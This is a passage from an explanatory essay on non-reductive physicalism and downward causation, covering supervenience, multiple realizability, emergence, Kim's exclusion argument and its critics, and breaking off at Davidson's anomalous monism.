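# Non-reductive physicalism and downward causation: can higher levels of organisation act on their own parts?

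## What is non-reductive physicalism, and what would downward causation be?

Non-reductive physicalism is a position in philosophy of mind and philosophy of science about how minds, organisms and other organised things relate to the matter they consist of. Its supporters hold that everything in nature is physical or wholly fixed by what is physical, so there are no souls or vital forces. They also hold that some properties of organised things, such as being thirsty or being alive, are real and have effects, but are not identical with any physical property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* calls this probably the most popular solution to the mind-body problem in Anglo-American philosophy.

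In downward causation, a higher-level thing or property would affect something at a lower level, for example if a thought made a neuron fire. This matters for non-reductive physicalism because if thirst has effects of its own, it eventually affects muscles, neurons and molecules. Critics doubt that a consistent physicalist can allow this.

Suppose a woman comes in from a run, thirsty, sees a glass of water on the table and reaches for it. One explanation of why her arm moved is that she was thirsty and believed the glass held water. Another is that neurons in her brain fired in a certain pattern, sending signals down her spinal cord that made muscles in her shoulder and arm contract. Both seem right. The puzzle is whether they describe one cause or two and, if two, whether the thirst does anything that the neurons have not already done.

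### Physicalism, properties and levels

Physicalism is the view that everything in nature is physical or wholly fixed by what is physical. Its traditional rival is the dualism of René Descartes, who held that the mind was a separate substance with no size or location. Few philosophers in this dispute believe in such substances, and the argument is about properties instead. A property is a feature that many things can share. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Causation* gives the example of a pumpkin and a squash that are both orange. Thirst is also a property, which the woman has and her dog may have too.

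Philosophers also speak of levels, in two senses. In the first, levels are layers of composition. Particles make up atoms, atoms make up molecules, and so on through cells and organs to whole organisms, with a science or two for each layer. In the second, which has nothing to do with size, one property can be higher-level than another property of the same thing. The woman's thirst is a higher-level property than the firing pattern in her brain because she has the thirst by virtue of having the firing pattern. Someone who claims that her thirst made a particular neuron fire is using both senses, because they are claiming that a higher-level property of the woman affected one of her small parts.

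Reductive physicalists think that thirst is identical with some physical property, much as the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Two concepts can pick out one property, so this view is consistent with people having known about thirst long before they knew about neurons. The philosopher Hilary Putnam points out in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967) that a person can know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though temperature is molecular motion.

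Identity comes in a stronger form, type identity, and a weaker one, token identity. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral but three tokens, or particular inscriptions. Likewise, thirst is a type of state, and the woman's thirst this afternoon is a token of it. Type identity is the claim that the property of being thirsty is a physical property. Token identity is only the claim that each particular episode of thirst is some particular physical event, so the woman's episode and the dog's could be physical events of quite different sorts. Type identity implies token identity, but not the reverse.

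A non-reductive physicalist can accept token identity, and many do. If the woman's thirst is an event in her brain, then it can move her arm, but this doesn't settle whether its being *thirst* makes any difference. An event has many properties, and only some of them matter to a given effect. When a soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass, the sound may have a meaning, but only its acoustic properties break the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mental Causation* (2003) uses this example, taken from Fred Dretske, to explain why token identity doesn't solve the problem. Perhaps the brain event moves the arm because of its electrical and chemical properties, and its being thirst matters no more than the meaning of the soprano's word.

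### Supervenience

Since the 1970s, philosophers have mostly used the notion of supervenience to make the phrase "wholly fixed by" more precise. Higher-level properties supervene on lower-level properties when things cannot differ at the higher level without also differing at the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Supervenience* illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy is worth less than the original and has a different author, but it cannot differ in the arrangement of colours on the canvas, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical facts about the painting.

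Physicalists usually want the version called strong supervenience. Let A be the family of higher-level properties (the mental ones, say) and B the family of lower-level ones. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience*, A strongly supervenes on B when, necessarily, whatever has a higher-level property F also has some lower-level property G that guarantees F, in the sense that nothing could possibly have G and lack F. In symbols:

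□∀x ∀F∈A [Fx → ∃G∈B (Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))]

The box means "necessarily", ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and the arrow means "if … then". Applied to the woman, the formula means that if she is thirsty, she has some physical property G such that anything with G, in any possible situation, is thirsty too. Without the inner box, the formula expresses weak supervenience, which compares things only within a single possible world and so allows for another world in which an exact physical duplicate of the woman is not thirsty.

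In the formula, G need not be the same property every time. The dependence can also be one-way. For example, one of her neurons could fire a millisecond later without changing how thirsty she is.

"Necessarily" here could mean that the laws of nature guarantee the connection (nomological necessity), or that it holds in every possible world, whatever its laws (metaphysical necessity). Even a follower of Descartes could accept the first reading, since a law might tie souls to brains, so physicalists need the second, which is stronger. It rules out the possibility of a world physically just like ours but populated by "zombies", who are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, think such a world is possible and reject physicalism for that reason.

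Supervenience is only a pattern of covariation. If thirst supervenes on the physical, it never varies without a physical variation, but this does not explain why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Supervenience* reports that many philosophers now prefer to speak of grounding for this reason, where one fact holds in virtue of another. Non-reductive physicalists have usually offered a more specific account.

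### Realization and multiple realizability

Their explanation starts from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Lack of water causes thirst, thirst makes an animal look for something to drink, and drinking ends the thirst. The realizer of thirst is the lower-level property that plays this role on a given occasion, which in the woman's case is presumably some pattern of neural activity. This explains supervenience, because anything with that neural activity, suitably connected to the rest of a body, has a state that plays the role, and being thirsty is just having such a state. Putnam observes that people already classify animals this way. They would not call an animal thirsty if its behaviour did not seem to aim at drinking and liquid did not satisfy it.

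If the role is what matters, different things could play it. A property is multiply realizable when many different lower-level properties can realize it, and Putnam used this idea to argue against identifying mental properties with brain properties. An identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that an organism is in if and only if it is in pain. Human, reptile and octopus brains must all be capable of that state, no creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it, and any extraterrestrial that turns out to feel pain must be in it too. Identity theorists made this kind of claim about every mental state, so a single exception would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that one exists. Mammals and octopuses can both be hungry, for example, but hunger very likely has a different physical basis in each. He presented this as an empirical claim that could be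 wrong. A universal brain state for pain is a very ambitious hypothesis, but it is conceivable, since octopuses and mammals evolved strikingly similar eyes from different kinds of cells.

In *Special Sciences* (1974), Jerry Fodor turned the point into a general account of why sciences such as psychology and economics do not reduce to physics. A psychological law might have the form S₁ → S₂, for example that anyone who is thirsty and sees water reaches for it, other things being equal. Reducing this law to physics, in Fodor's strict sense, requires a physical law P₁ → P₂ and two "bridge laws", one linking S₁ with P₁ and the other linking S₂ with P₂, each in both directions. P₁ and P₂ must also be physical kinds, meaning kinds that appear in physical laws.

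Fodor's own example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. The law covers monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that fitted all of them would be "wildly disjunctive": this arrangement of shells, *or* that arrangement of paper and ink, *or* … Fodor insisted that each exchange is a physical event, but he denied that all of them together form a kind in physics. A bridge law would also have to cover every possible monetary exchange, and there seems to be no hope of finding one that does.

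The argument is meant to preserve token identity while rejecting type identity. Reductionists have a good reply, which goes back to David Lewis in 1969. Suppose someone says that there is only one winning lottery number, that the winning number is 03, and that the winning number is 61. The contradiction disappears once one adds "per week" to the first claim, "this week" to the second and "last week" to the third. Perhaps "pain" works the same way, and refers to one physical property in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature is a precedent for this reply. It is one thing in a gas, another in a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, and another in a plasma, yet physicists treat it as a model case of reduction.

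Jaegwon Kim developed this reply in detail (Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*). He restricts each bridge law to one type of structure, so that if something belongs to structure type S, it has mental property M if and only if it has physical property P. Psychology then reduces to physics separately for each type of structure. Endicott, in *Species-Specific Properties*, summarizes the strategy as the view that human pain does not have many realizers, although pain in general does.

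Even a single species may be too broad a category for reducing psychology to neurobiology, because brains differ from person to person, and one person's brain reorganises itself after injury or with learning. Kim grants this possibility but answers that the types can be made as narrow as necessary, down to one individual at one time. Neuroscientists could not do much with types that narrow, but in his view each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. He also notes that researchers look for mechanisms common to a whole species and evidently expect to find them. Some critics go further and question whether multiple realization is nearly as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed.

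Ned Block asked what all pains have in common on this view. Kim answers that they share a functional pattern but nothing intrinsic, which is as much as a functionalist can offer. He suggests treating pain in general like jade. The concept of jade is legitimate, but it covers two different minerals and doesn't correspond to a single mineral kind.

The exchange leaves non-reductive physicalists with less than they wanted. If thirst has different realizers, it follows logically that thirst is not identical with any one of them. It does not follow that thirst in general is a further property with its own effects, since it could be a useful concept that covers many physical properties. But reductionists lose some generality each time they narrow the types. "Thirsty animals look for water" is true of dogs, people and perhaps octopuses, and a list of separate laws for separate brains does not include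 that generalization.

### Weak and strong emergence

An emergent property depends on a thing's parts but is also in some way independent of them. The usual dividing line between kinds of independence is the causal closure of physics, the principle that every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If you trace the movement of the woman's arm back through muscle fibres, motor neurons and brain, the principle implies that you can find a complete physical cause for each step. The principle alone allows for additional non-physical causes, though some writers use "closure" for a stronger claim that rules them out. It is an empirical claim, so it could turn out to be false.

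Weakly emergent properties are distinctive higher-level properties that are compatible with closure, while strongly emergent ones have fundamentally new causal powers that violate it. The difference would show up in the predictions of a physicist who knew the exact state of every particle in and around the woman, knew all the laws that particles obey outside living brains, and could calculate without limit. If her thirst is weakly emergent, the physicist would correctly predict what her neurons do (or the odds, if the laws are matters of chance), without the word "thirst" ever appearing in the calculation. If it is strongly emergent, the predictions would be wrong about some of the particles in her brain.

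The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emergent Properties* also lists a variety of strong emergence in which the brain gives rise to conscious qualities that have no effects. This is compatible with causal closure, but qualities without effects cannot exert downward causation. Non-reductive physicalism belongs with weak emergence. A strong emergentist is not a physicalist, even if they agree that thirst varies with the state of the brain as a matter of natural law.

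Strong emergence is the older idea. In 1843 John Stuart Mill argued that the behaviour of living things is not a simple sum of what their elements do separately, and that special laws govern such cases alongside the basic physical laws, which still hold. A line of British philosophers followed him, and C. D. Broad stated the idea most carefully in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (Broad, 1925). He called a characteristic property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in wholes where they are arranged differently.

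A clock fails the test because someone who has never seen one can work out what it will do from its plan and the general laws of mechanics. Silver chloride seemed to Broad to pass. As far as anyone then knew, you could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have to examine silver chloride itself to learn its properties. Broad still thought these properties depended on the parts and how they were combined. Silver and chlorine combined in the right way always yield them, so they supervene as a matter of law, but no more general law explains that law. In *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), the book that contains the chapter, Broad describes the rival view, which he called Mechanism, as one in which each particle follows one elementary law however complex the collection it has joined.

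Within a few years of his definition, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds, and molecular biology later did something similar for the chemistry of life. These explanations left the definition intact but removed its best examples, and British emergentism faded with them. In 1992, Brian McLaughlin wrote that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for the new powers emergentism required.

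Interest returned in several fields from the late 1960s. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry argued that consciousness acts on the brain that produces it, and in 1974 the social scientist Donald Campbell coined the term "downward causation". In the same years, Putnam and Fodor were arguing for irreducible properties, without meaning to challenge physics. The study of complex non-linear systems then drew in more scientists, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the main revival to the 1970s.

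### Three claims under one name

People who argue about downward causation often have different things in mind, and some of the disagreement goes away once one separates them.

When the woman's hand lifts the glass, it also lifts several septillion water molecules. Nobody disputes that a large thing can move many small things outside itself. Reductionists accept this too, and add that the hand is itself an arrangement of particles. Such examples therefore cannot settle anything about the relation between a whole and its own parts.

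A much bolder claim is that a whole determines its own parts at the same moment, so that the woman's being thirsty at noon makes certain of her neurons fire at noon. This looks circular. By supervenience, what her neurons and the rest of her body are doing at noon fixes whether she is thirsty at noon, and it is hard to see how her thirst could also be responsible for the activity that gives rise to it. Defenders may reply that the relation is one of organisation or constraint, rather than one event producing another. They then need to explain what the relation is and why it counts as causation.

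An intermediate claim is that a whole changes its own parts at a later time. The woman's thirst leads her to drink, and a little later the neurons whose firing made up her thirst fall quiet. The cause comes before the effect, so the causation is not circular. Even a reductionist can accept this description by taking "her thirst" to refer to the earlier state of her neurons. A non-reductive physicalist must also claim that thirst, as a property distinct from its realizer, contributed to what the neurons did next. But if physics is causally closed, the earlier physical state was already enough to cause the later one, and Kim argues that this leaves no causal contribution for the thirst to make.

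## Why do reductionists argue that higher-level causes are redundant?

Kim's argument that a complete physical cause leaves no causal role for thirst is known as the exclusion argument, or the supervenience argument. He reworked it over more than two decades, and much of the defence of non-reductive physicalism since then has been a reply to it. The argument is meant to show that five claims, all attractive to a non-reductive physicalist, cannot all be true.

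### The argument in steps

The five claims are these:

- Distinctness: no mental property is identical with a physical property.
- Efficacy: mental properties have effects.
- Supervenience: whoever has a mental property also has some physical property that guarantees it.
- Closure: every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Exclusion: an effect with one sufficient cause has no second, distinct cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination.

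An effect is overdetermined when it has two separate causes, each enough to produce it alone. The standard example is a firing squad in which two bullets hit the victim at the same instant.

Let M be the woman's thirst, and M* her intention to reach for the glass, which the thirst seems to cause. Let P and P* be the neural properties that realize M and M*. "M causes M*" means that this instance of thirst causes this instance of the intention. Kim (2006) states the argument briefly in prose in *Emergence*, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri break a 2005 version into numbered steps in *The "Supervenience Argument"*. A simplified version follows.

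Stage one:

1. Suppose that M causes M*. (Efficacy)
2. M* has a realizer, P*, which guarantees that M* is present. (Supervenience)
3. So M can cause M* only by causing P*.

Stage two:

4. M also has a realizer, P. (Supervenience)
5. P* has a sufficient physical cause at the time of M, and P is the natural candidate. (Closure)
6. M is not identical with P. (Distinctness)
7. M and P do not overdetermine P*.
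8. So M does not cause P*. (Exclusion)
9. Step 8 contradicts step 3, so M does not cause M* after all.

Stage one rests on the idea that a cause can produce a state that depends on another state only by helping to bring about that other state. Once P* is present in the woman's brain, she has the intention, whether or not she was thirsty a moment earlier. So if her thirst produced the intention, it must have helped bring about P*. Kim compares this to taking ibuprofen, which relieves a pain by getting rid of the neural state that the pain depends on. If he is right, causation between two mental states requires downward causation, and a psychologist who says that one thought led to another is committed to the view that thoughts affect neurons.

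Marras and Yli-Vakkuri do not see why "the thirst caused it" and "its realizer was present" should compete as explanations of the intention. But the argument can skip this stage and start at step 3. As Corry (2013) observes in *Emerging from the Causal Drain*, almost anyone who thinks that minds have effects already thinks that an intention can raise an arm, and an arm's rising is a physical event.

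In stage two, Kim rejects the option of keeping both causes by placing them in a chain, where P causes M and M then causes P*. The woman is thirsty in having P, at the same moment, so P does not cause her thirst and M is not a later link in a chain. P and M are therefore simultaneous candidates for the cause of P*, and closure is a reason to choose P.

These steps do not depend on M being mental. Corry points out that if "mental" is replaced with "high-level" throughout, the argument applies to any property that supervenes on physical properties without being identical with one of them. Each position on the mind-body problem has to reject at least one step.

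| Position | What it gives up | What its supporters say about thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | It is a physical cause under another name |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | It has causes but no effects |
| Strong emergentism | Closure | It makes neurons do what physics alone would not |
| Non-reductive physicalism | Exclusion | It and its realizer both cause the movement |
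| Dualism with two sufficient causes | Step 7 | It and the brain state each suffice for the movement |

Supervenience is missing from the middle column because most of these positions can accept it. Kim needs only the version in which laws of nature provide the guarantee, and strong emergentists agree that there are such laws. He thought that no physicalist could give up closure, and that hardly anyone would want to give up efficacy. He also thought exclusion was nearly true by definition, which left distinctness as the premise to reject.

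### Why not accept two causes?

The simplest reply would be that her arm's movement is always overdetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual reasons for rejecting this: it would be an intolerable coincidence if two independent processes converged on the same movement every time anyone acted, and it would be bad engineering. These are good reasons against a dualist who believes in souls, since nothing obvious explains why the soul and the brain should keep producing the same result. They are much weaker against a physicalist, because if P guarantees M, it is no coincidence that both are present.

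Kim gave another reason in his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*. He considers a situation as much like the actual one as possible, except that P is absent. If M was really sufficient for P*, then M would cause P* there without any physical cause, and closure would fail. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, replies that Kim has picked the wrong situation. Suppose that Hurricane Edna damaged a town. If winds in the days before had blown in air from somewhere else, the storm would have consisted of different molecules, but it might still have done similar damage. Likewise, if the woman had lacked P, she might have been thirsty because of some slightly different neural property, which would then have been the physical cause, so closure would still hold.

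Thomas Kroedel uses a test for overdetermination that makes the contrast with the firing squad exact. In *The Exclusion Problem*, a chapter of his book *Mental Causation*, he says that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would still have produced it without the other. Applied to M and P, that gives two conditionals:

- If M had occurred without P, P* would still have occurred.
- If P had occurred without M, P* would still have occurred.

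For a physicalist, the second conditional has an impossible "if" clause, because P guarantees M. Logicians count any such conditional as true, but only in an empty sense. The first conditional may well be false. Kroedel gives the example of a headache that makes someone reach for an aspirin. If that person had had a headache without the usual firing of nerve fibres, different tissue might have been producing it, and nothing ensures that this tissue would have had the right connections to move the hand. Kroedel admits that this depends on empirical facts about what else could realize a headache and how easily. If the nearest alternative is a slight change in the firing pattern, as in Block's hurricane, the hand would probably still move.

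By 2005 Kim agreed that M and P are not a real case of overdetermination, because they are not independent. He thought this helped his argument, since it rules out the one exception that the exclusion principle allows. Several of his critics conclude instead that causes so closely related do not compete.

### Kim's alternative: functional reduction

Kim concluded that thirst can have causal power, but only if it is not distinct from what realizes it. He offered a method for showing that it is not distinct, which he called functional reduction. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) illustrates the method with genes. The first step is to define a gene by its causal role, as whatever mechanism transmits characteristics from parents to offspring. Scientists then look for what plays that role, and find DNA. Finally, they need a theory of how DNA plays it. Only the first step is philosophical,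 and the others took many years of research.

Suppose thirst could also be defined by its causal role, and neuroscientists found a neural state N that plays that role in humans. We could then deduce that the woman is thirsty from this definition, the fact that she is in N, and the facts about what causes N and what N causes, without using a law that links N with thirst.

This is the main difference from the older model of reduction by bridge laws, which Fodor attacked. A bridge law such as "whoever is in N is thirsty" would also let us deduce that she is thirsty, but it would not explain why N goes with thirst rather than with hunger or nothing. Kim observes that even a dualist could accept such laws, since they only state correlations. He concludes that when Putnam and Fodor argued from multiple realizability that there are no bridge laws, they were attacking a kind of reduction that would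 have settled little anyway.

To explain causation under functional reduction, Kim relies on what he calls the causal inheritance principle: if someone has a functional property in virtue of having one of its realizers, that instance of the property has exactly the same causal powers as that instance of the realizer. This afternoon's thirst can therefore do exactly what this afternoon's N can do. Kim then asks what would be gained by counting them as two, given that nobody could ever detect the difference. If they are one, the exclusion argument has no second cause to rule out, and the woman's thirst moved her arm because her thirst was N.

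That settles the question for instances of thirst. For thirst in general, Kim prefers to keep the concept and give up the property, as he earlier suggested for pain and jade. He argues that two realizers count as different only if they differ in what they cause, so a property with many realizers must be a causal mixture, unfit for scientific laws. But realizers can differ in many effects and still share the ones that a particular law mentions. An octopus's thirst and a dog's might respond differently to the same drug, yet both might make the animal seek water.

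Kim also doubted that the method works for everything in the mind. A definition by causal role seems to capture what it is to believe or want something, but not how thirst feels. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia. Kim observed that engineers have some idea of how to build a device that perceives, stores information and draws inferences, but no idea where to begin with one that has feelings, short of copying a creature that already has them. He thought that defining qualia by their effects would amount to denying that they exist.

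In his later book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), Kim narrows the exception. He argues that people's behaviour reveals similarities and differences between their qualia, so those relations are reducible in principle. Someone picking ripe tomatoes needs red and green to look different, but how either colour looks in itself makes no difference to the task. Only this intrinsic look resists reduction, so Kim concludes that physicalism is nearly, but not entirely, true.

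The exception is still awkward for him. If the feel of thirst is not identical with anything physical, his own argument implies that it has no effects. The woman drinks because of a state that plays the role of thirst, and the feeling of unpleasant dryness contributes nothing. Limiting epiphenomenalism to feelings will do little to satisfy someone who finds it incredible.

### Does causation drain away to the bottom?

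If the steps work for any property that supervenes on physical properties, they seem to apply to far too many properties. The woman's neural properties supervene on the biochemical properties of her brain, which supervene on its atomic properties, which supervene on the properties of its elementary particles. By the same reasoning, the biochemical properties would pre-empt the neural ones, the atomic properties would pre-empt the biochemical ones, and the properties of the particles would pre-empt the atomic ones. Block finds it hard to believe that nothing above the level of fundamental physics ever causes anything.

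Block's stronger charge is that if there is no fundamental level, there would be no causation at all. Matter might divide without end, with different properties at each stage. Each level would then lose its causal powers to the one below, and there would be no level where the powers could finally reside. In 2003 Block cited physicists who thought the particles then listed as elementary might have smaller constituents, and he took it to be an open question in physics whether the series ever stops.

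Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing in court that cancer may never have killed anyone, since physicists have not yet established that matter has a bottom level. Cancer clearly does cause death, even though the existence of a bottom level is an open question, so any reasoning that makes cancer's effects depend on a bottom level must contain a mistake. Block thinks the mistake is the exclusion principle. He also considers the objection that the lawyer relies on a doubtful inference about infinite series, because each level could perhaps lose its causal powers to the level below without causation disappearing altogether. He replies that this only gives the lawyer a second open question to appeal to, this time in logic.

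Kim had anticipated the worry in *Mind in a Physical World*, and Block quotes his replies at length. In the first, Kim distinguishes two hierarchies. One runs from large objects to their parts, such as from Socrates to his cells and molecules. The other runs from an object's higher-order properties to the properties of the same object that realize them, such as from Socrates's pain to the neural property on which it depends. Exclusion operates only within the second hierarchy, so it never transfers powers from Socrates to his molecules. Large objects keep powers that none of their parts have, such as a sixty-kilogram woman's power to push a bathroom scale to sixty.

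Block accepts this but thinks it misses the difficulty. Even if all the properties in the series belong to Socrates, his psychological properties still supervene on his neural ones, his neural ones on his biochemical ones, and so on down to properties such as *having particles arranged in such-and-such a way*. Causal powers can therefore still drain from one of his properties to another. Kim acknowledged that a problem of exclusion within a single level remained.

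His second reply is meant to stop that drain as well. It uses the notion of a micro-based property, which is the property of consisting of certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. An object has such a property when it divides completely into non-overlapping parts a₁ … aₙ such that:

P₁(a₁) & P₂(a₂) & … & Pₙ(aₙ) & R(a₁, …, aₙ)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are properties of the individual parts, and R is the relation that holds them together. Being a water molecule, for example, is having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in a particular way. Kim argues that this property is identical with having atoms so arranged, rather than merely dependent on the arrangement. Since there is only one property, there are no rival causes for the exclusion argument to apply to, and no causal power drains to a lower level. The causal powers of thirst pass to a neural property but go no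 further, because the neural property is identical with a biochemical configuration, which is identical with an atomic one.

This is a good answer to the bottomless case. A chain of identities could continue downward forever without losing causal power, because it would involve only one property under endlessly many descriptions. Kim can also argue that Block's objection applies to non-reductionists instead, since causal powers drain away only if each level is distinct from the one below.

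Block therefore disputes the identities. A property cannot be identical with one micro-configuration if several different ones give rise to it, and he argues that this is common well outside psychology. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but solid bodies of either are rigid, and rigid bodies obey the same law about the conservation of angular momentum as long as they stay rigid. Temperature has one basis in a gas and another in a solid, but heating a sealed gas raises its pressure whatever the basis of temperature in solids. If multiple realization disqualifies thirst as a cause, multiple composition should disqualify rigidity and temperature too.

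Kim can answer as he did for pain, by splitting rigidity into rigidity-in-diamond and rigidity-in-glass and identifying each with the structure of that material. Each spinning disc would then still have a physical property that explains its motion. But he would have to deny that a diamond disc and a glass one behave alike because of a property they share, which is how mechanics textbooks treat them. Block replies that anyone who denies this needs to give a reason. Laws about particles are more accurate, since they also predict when a rigid body will break, but it is unclear why a more accurate law should prevent a less accurate one from describing a cause. The dispute over causation as such ends roughly in a tie, but it shows that thirst has no weaker a claim to be a cause than rigidity does, so a reductionist cannot present the loss of higher-level causes as a problem only for minds.

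### What notion of causation does the argument need?

Corry's objection does not depend on the drainage dispute. He notices that Kim gives two reasons for thinking that P causes P*, and that one could fail while the other holds.

In what Corry calls the Direct Argument, Kim gets this result without using closure. P is sufficient by natural law for M, and M is assumed to be sufficient for P*. So P is sufficient for P*, and therefore causes it. Corry asks what "causes" must mean for this to work. If causing something just means being sufficient for it by law, then P also causes M, and there is a causal chain from P through M to P*. Nobody thinks that the links in a chain exclude one another. Kim could add that causes must come before their effects, which would stop P from causing M. But Corry gives an example from physics in which exclusion fails on this notion too.

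In a Stern–Gerlach experiment, physicists send a beam of particles through an uneven magnetic field. If the particles have a property called spin with the value ½, the beam splits in two. Electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons, have spin ½, and they are also the only particles with a mass of 0.511 million electronvolts. Corry holds that natural law connects that mass to that spin. Each property is then sufficient by law for the beam to split, without the coincidence of independent causes found in a firing squad.

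A natural response is that only the spin produces the deflection and the mass merely accompanies it. This relies on a stricter notion of causation, in which a cause has to produce its effect and not just guarantee it. Kim did have such a notion in mind, and perhaps exclusion is true of it. But then the first half of the Direct Argument fails, because if P guarantees M and M *produces* P*, it doesn't follow that P produces P*. Corry concludes that no notion of causation is both loose enough to pass from M to P and strict enough for exclusion.

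This does not defeat the version in the numbered steps, because that version takes the physical cause directly from closure. Corry's answer to that version helps only strong emergentists. They deny that the properties of individual particles account for every physical effect, so an argument that starts from closure assumes what they dispute. He recommends emergentism to anyone attracted to the strict notion of causation, though whether they can reject closure depends on evidence about physics. His answer does not help non-reductive physicalists who accept closure, as he acknowledges, so they have to question exclusion instead.

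The strict notion also creates a problem for Kim. In Horgan and McLaughlin's collection *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2022), named after Kim's book, Kevin Morris mentions Barry Loewer's doubt about whether production has any place in fundamental physics. If it has none, the success of physics no longer supports closure in the sense Kim needs, which is that every physical effect has a physical cause that *produces* it.

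### Is the exclusion principle true?

Kim said surprisingly little in favour of the principle his argument depends on most. In 1989 he stated it in terms of explanation, saying that an event cannot have more than one complete and independent explanation. He later restated it in terms of causes and called it "virtually an analytic truth with not much content". Some philosophers still use the explanatory form. In *Exclusion Excluded*, Weslake (2024) defines the problem as finding a principled reason to reject one of four claims, one of which is that a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties rules out any other.

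Árnadóttir and Crane argue in *There is no Exclusion Problem* that Kim has confused his principle with a weaker one. The weaker principle is that an event with two *independently* sufficient causes is overdetermined, which is close to true by definition. Kim's principle applies to any two distinct sufficient causes, even if they are not independent. Non-reductive physicalists hold that a mental property and its realizer are distinct but not independent, so the weaker principle gives them no trouble. Kim needs the stronger principle, and it requires an argument.

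They also think it conflicts with ordinary judgements about causes. When a hammer rests on soft clay, the hammer makes a dent, and so does its head. The hammer and its head are different things, but nobody would say they overdetermine the dent. Similarly, when someone lowers a copper statue into a tub, the water rises. Many philosophers hold that the statue is distinct from the copper that constitutes it, because the copper could survive being hammered flat and the statue could not. If they are right, two things raise the water, and the statue adds nothing to what the copper does.

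Árnadóttir and Crane count both the hammer and its head as sufficient causes, even though the clay also has to be soft. They argue that the causes people actually identify are sufficient *in the circumstances*, and that almost no cause is sufficient whatever the circumstances. A short circuit, for example, starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something to burn.

Their most important criticism concerns the reasoning behind the principle. Kim wrote that there is nothing to an instance of a functional property over and above its realizer, so crediting it with additional powers would be "tantamount to belief in magic". Árnadóttir and Crane agree that it has no additional powers, but they dispute the unstated next step, that something without additional powers is not a cause at all. If thirst depends on its realizer without being identical with it, we should still expect it to have no powers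 beyond the realizer's, so the lack of extra powers cannot show that the two are identical. Kim needs a reason to think that every distinct cause must contribute something new, and they find none that does not already assume that non-reductive physicalism is false.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find a similar assumption elsewhere in the argument. Non-reductive physicalists state Distinctness as a claim about properties, that thirst in general is not N in general, whereas Step 6 is a claim about particular instances, that this afternoon's thirst is not this afternoon's N. To get from the first claim to the second, Kim needs an assumption about when two events are identical, which a physicalist who accepts token identity will reject. But even if one event is an instance of both thirst and N, one can still ask which property made the difference to the arm, as with the soprano and the glass.

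A defender of exclusion can reply that the hammer dents the clay only by having a head that dents it, so the whole hammer could be called a cause in a borrowed sense. A reductionist will readily say the same of thirst. The defender can also narrow the principle. Kroedel describes a court where two jurors must agree in order to convict. Both votes to convict cause the prisoner to go to jail, and they occur together, but they do not overdetermine the outcome. Neither vote is sufficient alone, so the case is not a counterexample to a principle about sufficient causes. It does refute the simpler claim that no effect has two causes at once, and Kroedel responds by restricting that claim to pairs of one mental and one physical cause. The original problem then returns, and the jurors and the hammer are not relevant to it. But such a narrow principle looks ad hoc. Someone who doubts that thirst and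 its realizer compete will not accept it merely because its wording avoids every other example.

Morris proposes a better defence. He concedes that the exclusion principle is not true by definition and that an effect could coherently have both a mental and a physical cause, but he objects that the overall picture is extravagant. In a firing squad, each shot makes its own noise and each bullet takes its own path through the air, so each has effects that the other lacks. In non-reductive physicalism, by contrast, everything that thirst causes also has a sufficient physical cause, and the same is true of every other higher-level property. By Ockham's razor, the rule that one should not believe in more things than one needs, such causes look like strong candidates for removal. Pointing out how closely thirst depends on its realizer does not answer this objection, because that close dependence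 guarantees that thirst never acts alone.

The argument now rests on simplicity, which can make non-reductive physicalism less attractive but cannot show that it is contradictory, as Kim set out to do. Morris himself allows that philosophers disagree about how much simplicity counts against things that the physical facts already necessitate. Non-reductive physicalists can add that reductionists lose generality when they simplify, since they no longer treat thirst as a single property that different species share. For that reply to succeed, they still have to explain how thirst can be a cause when its realizer is already sufficient for the effect. They could do so by showing that the causal powers of thirst are a subset of its realizer's, for instance, or that causes are whatever makes the difference to an effect.

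## Can a higher-level property share its realizer's causal work without being identical with it?

Non-reductive physicalists need a relation between thirst and its realizer that is close enough to stop the two from competing as causes but is not identity. The earliest proposal leaves very little difference between them, since it treats the woman's thirst and the activity in her brain as one event.

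### One event under two descriptions

Donald Davidson defended this view in *Mental Events* (1970) and called it anomalous monism. He started from three principles that seem to conflict, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives roughly as follows:

- Some mental events causally interact with physical events.
- If one event causes another, a strict law covers them both. A strict law has no exceptions, though it may deal in probabilities.
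- No strict laws allow anyone to predict or explain mental events.

Davidson's reason for the last principle was that you can't attribute beliefs and desires to someone without assuming that she is mostly reasonable. If the woman says she is thirsty but pushes the glass away, you look for another belief that would make sense of this, perhaps that the water is dirty. Physicists need no such assumption about electrons, so Davidson thought that no exceptionless law could connect mental and physical descriptions.

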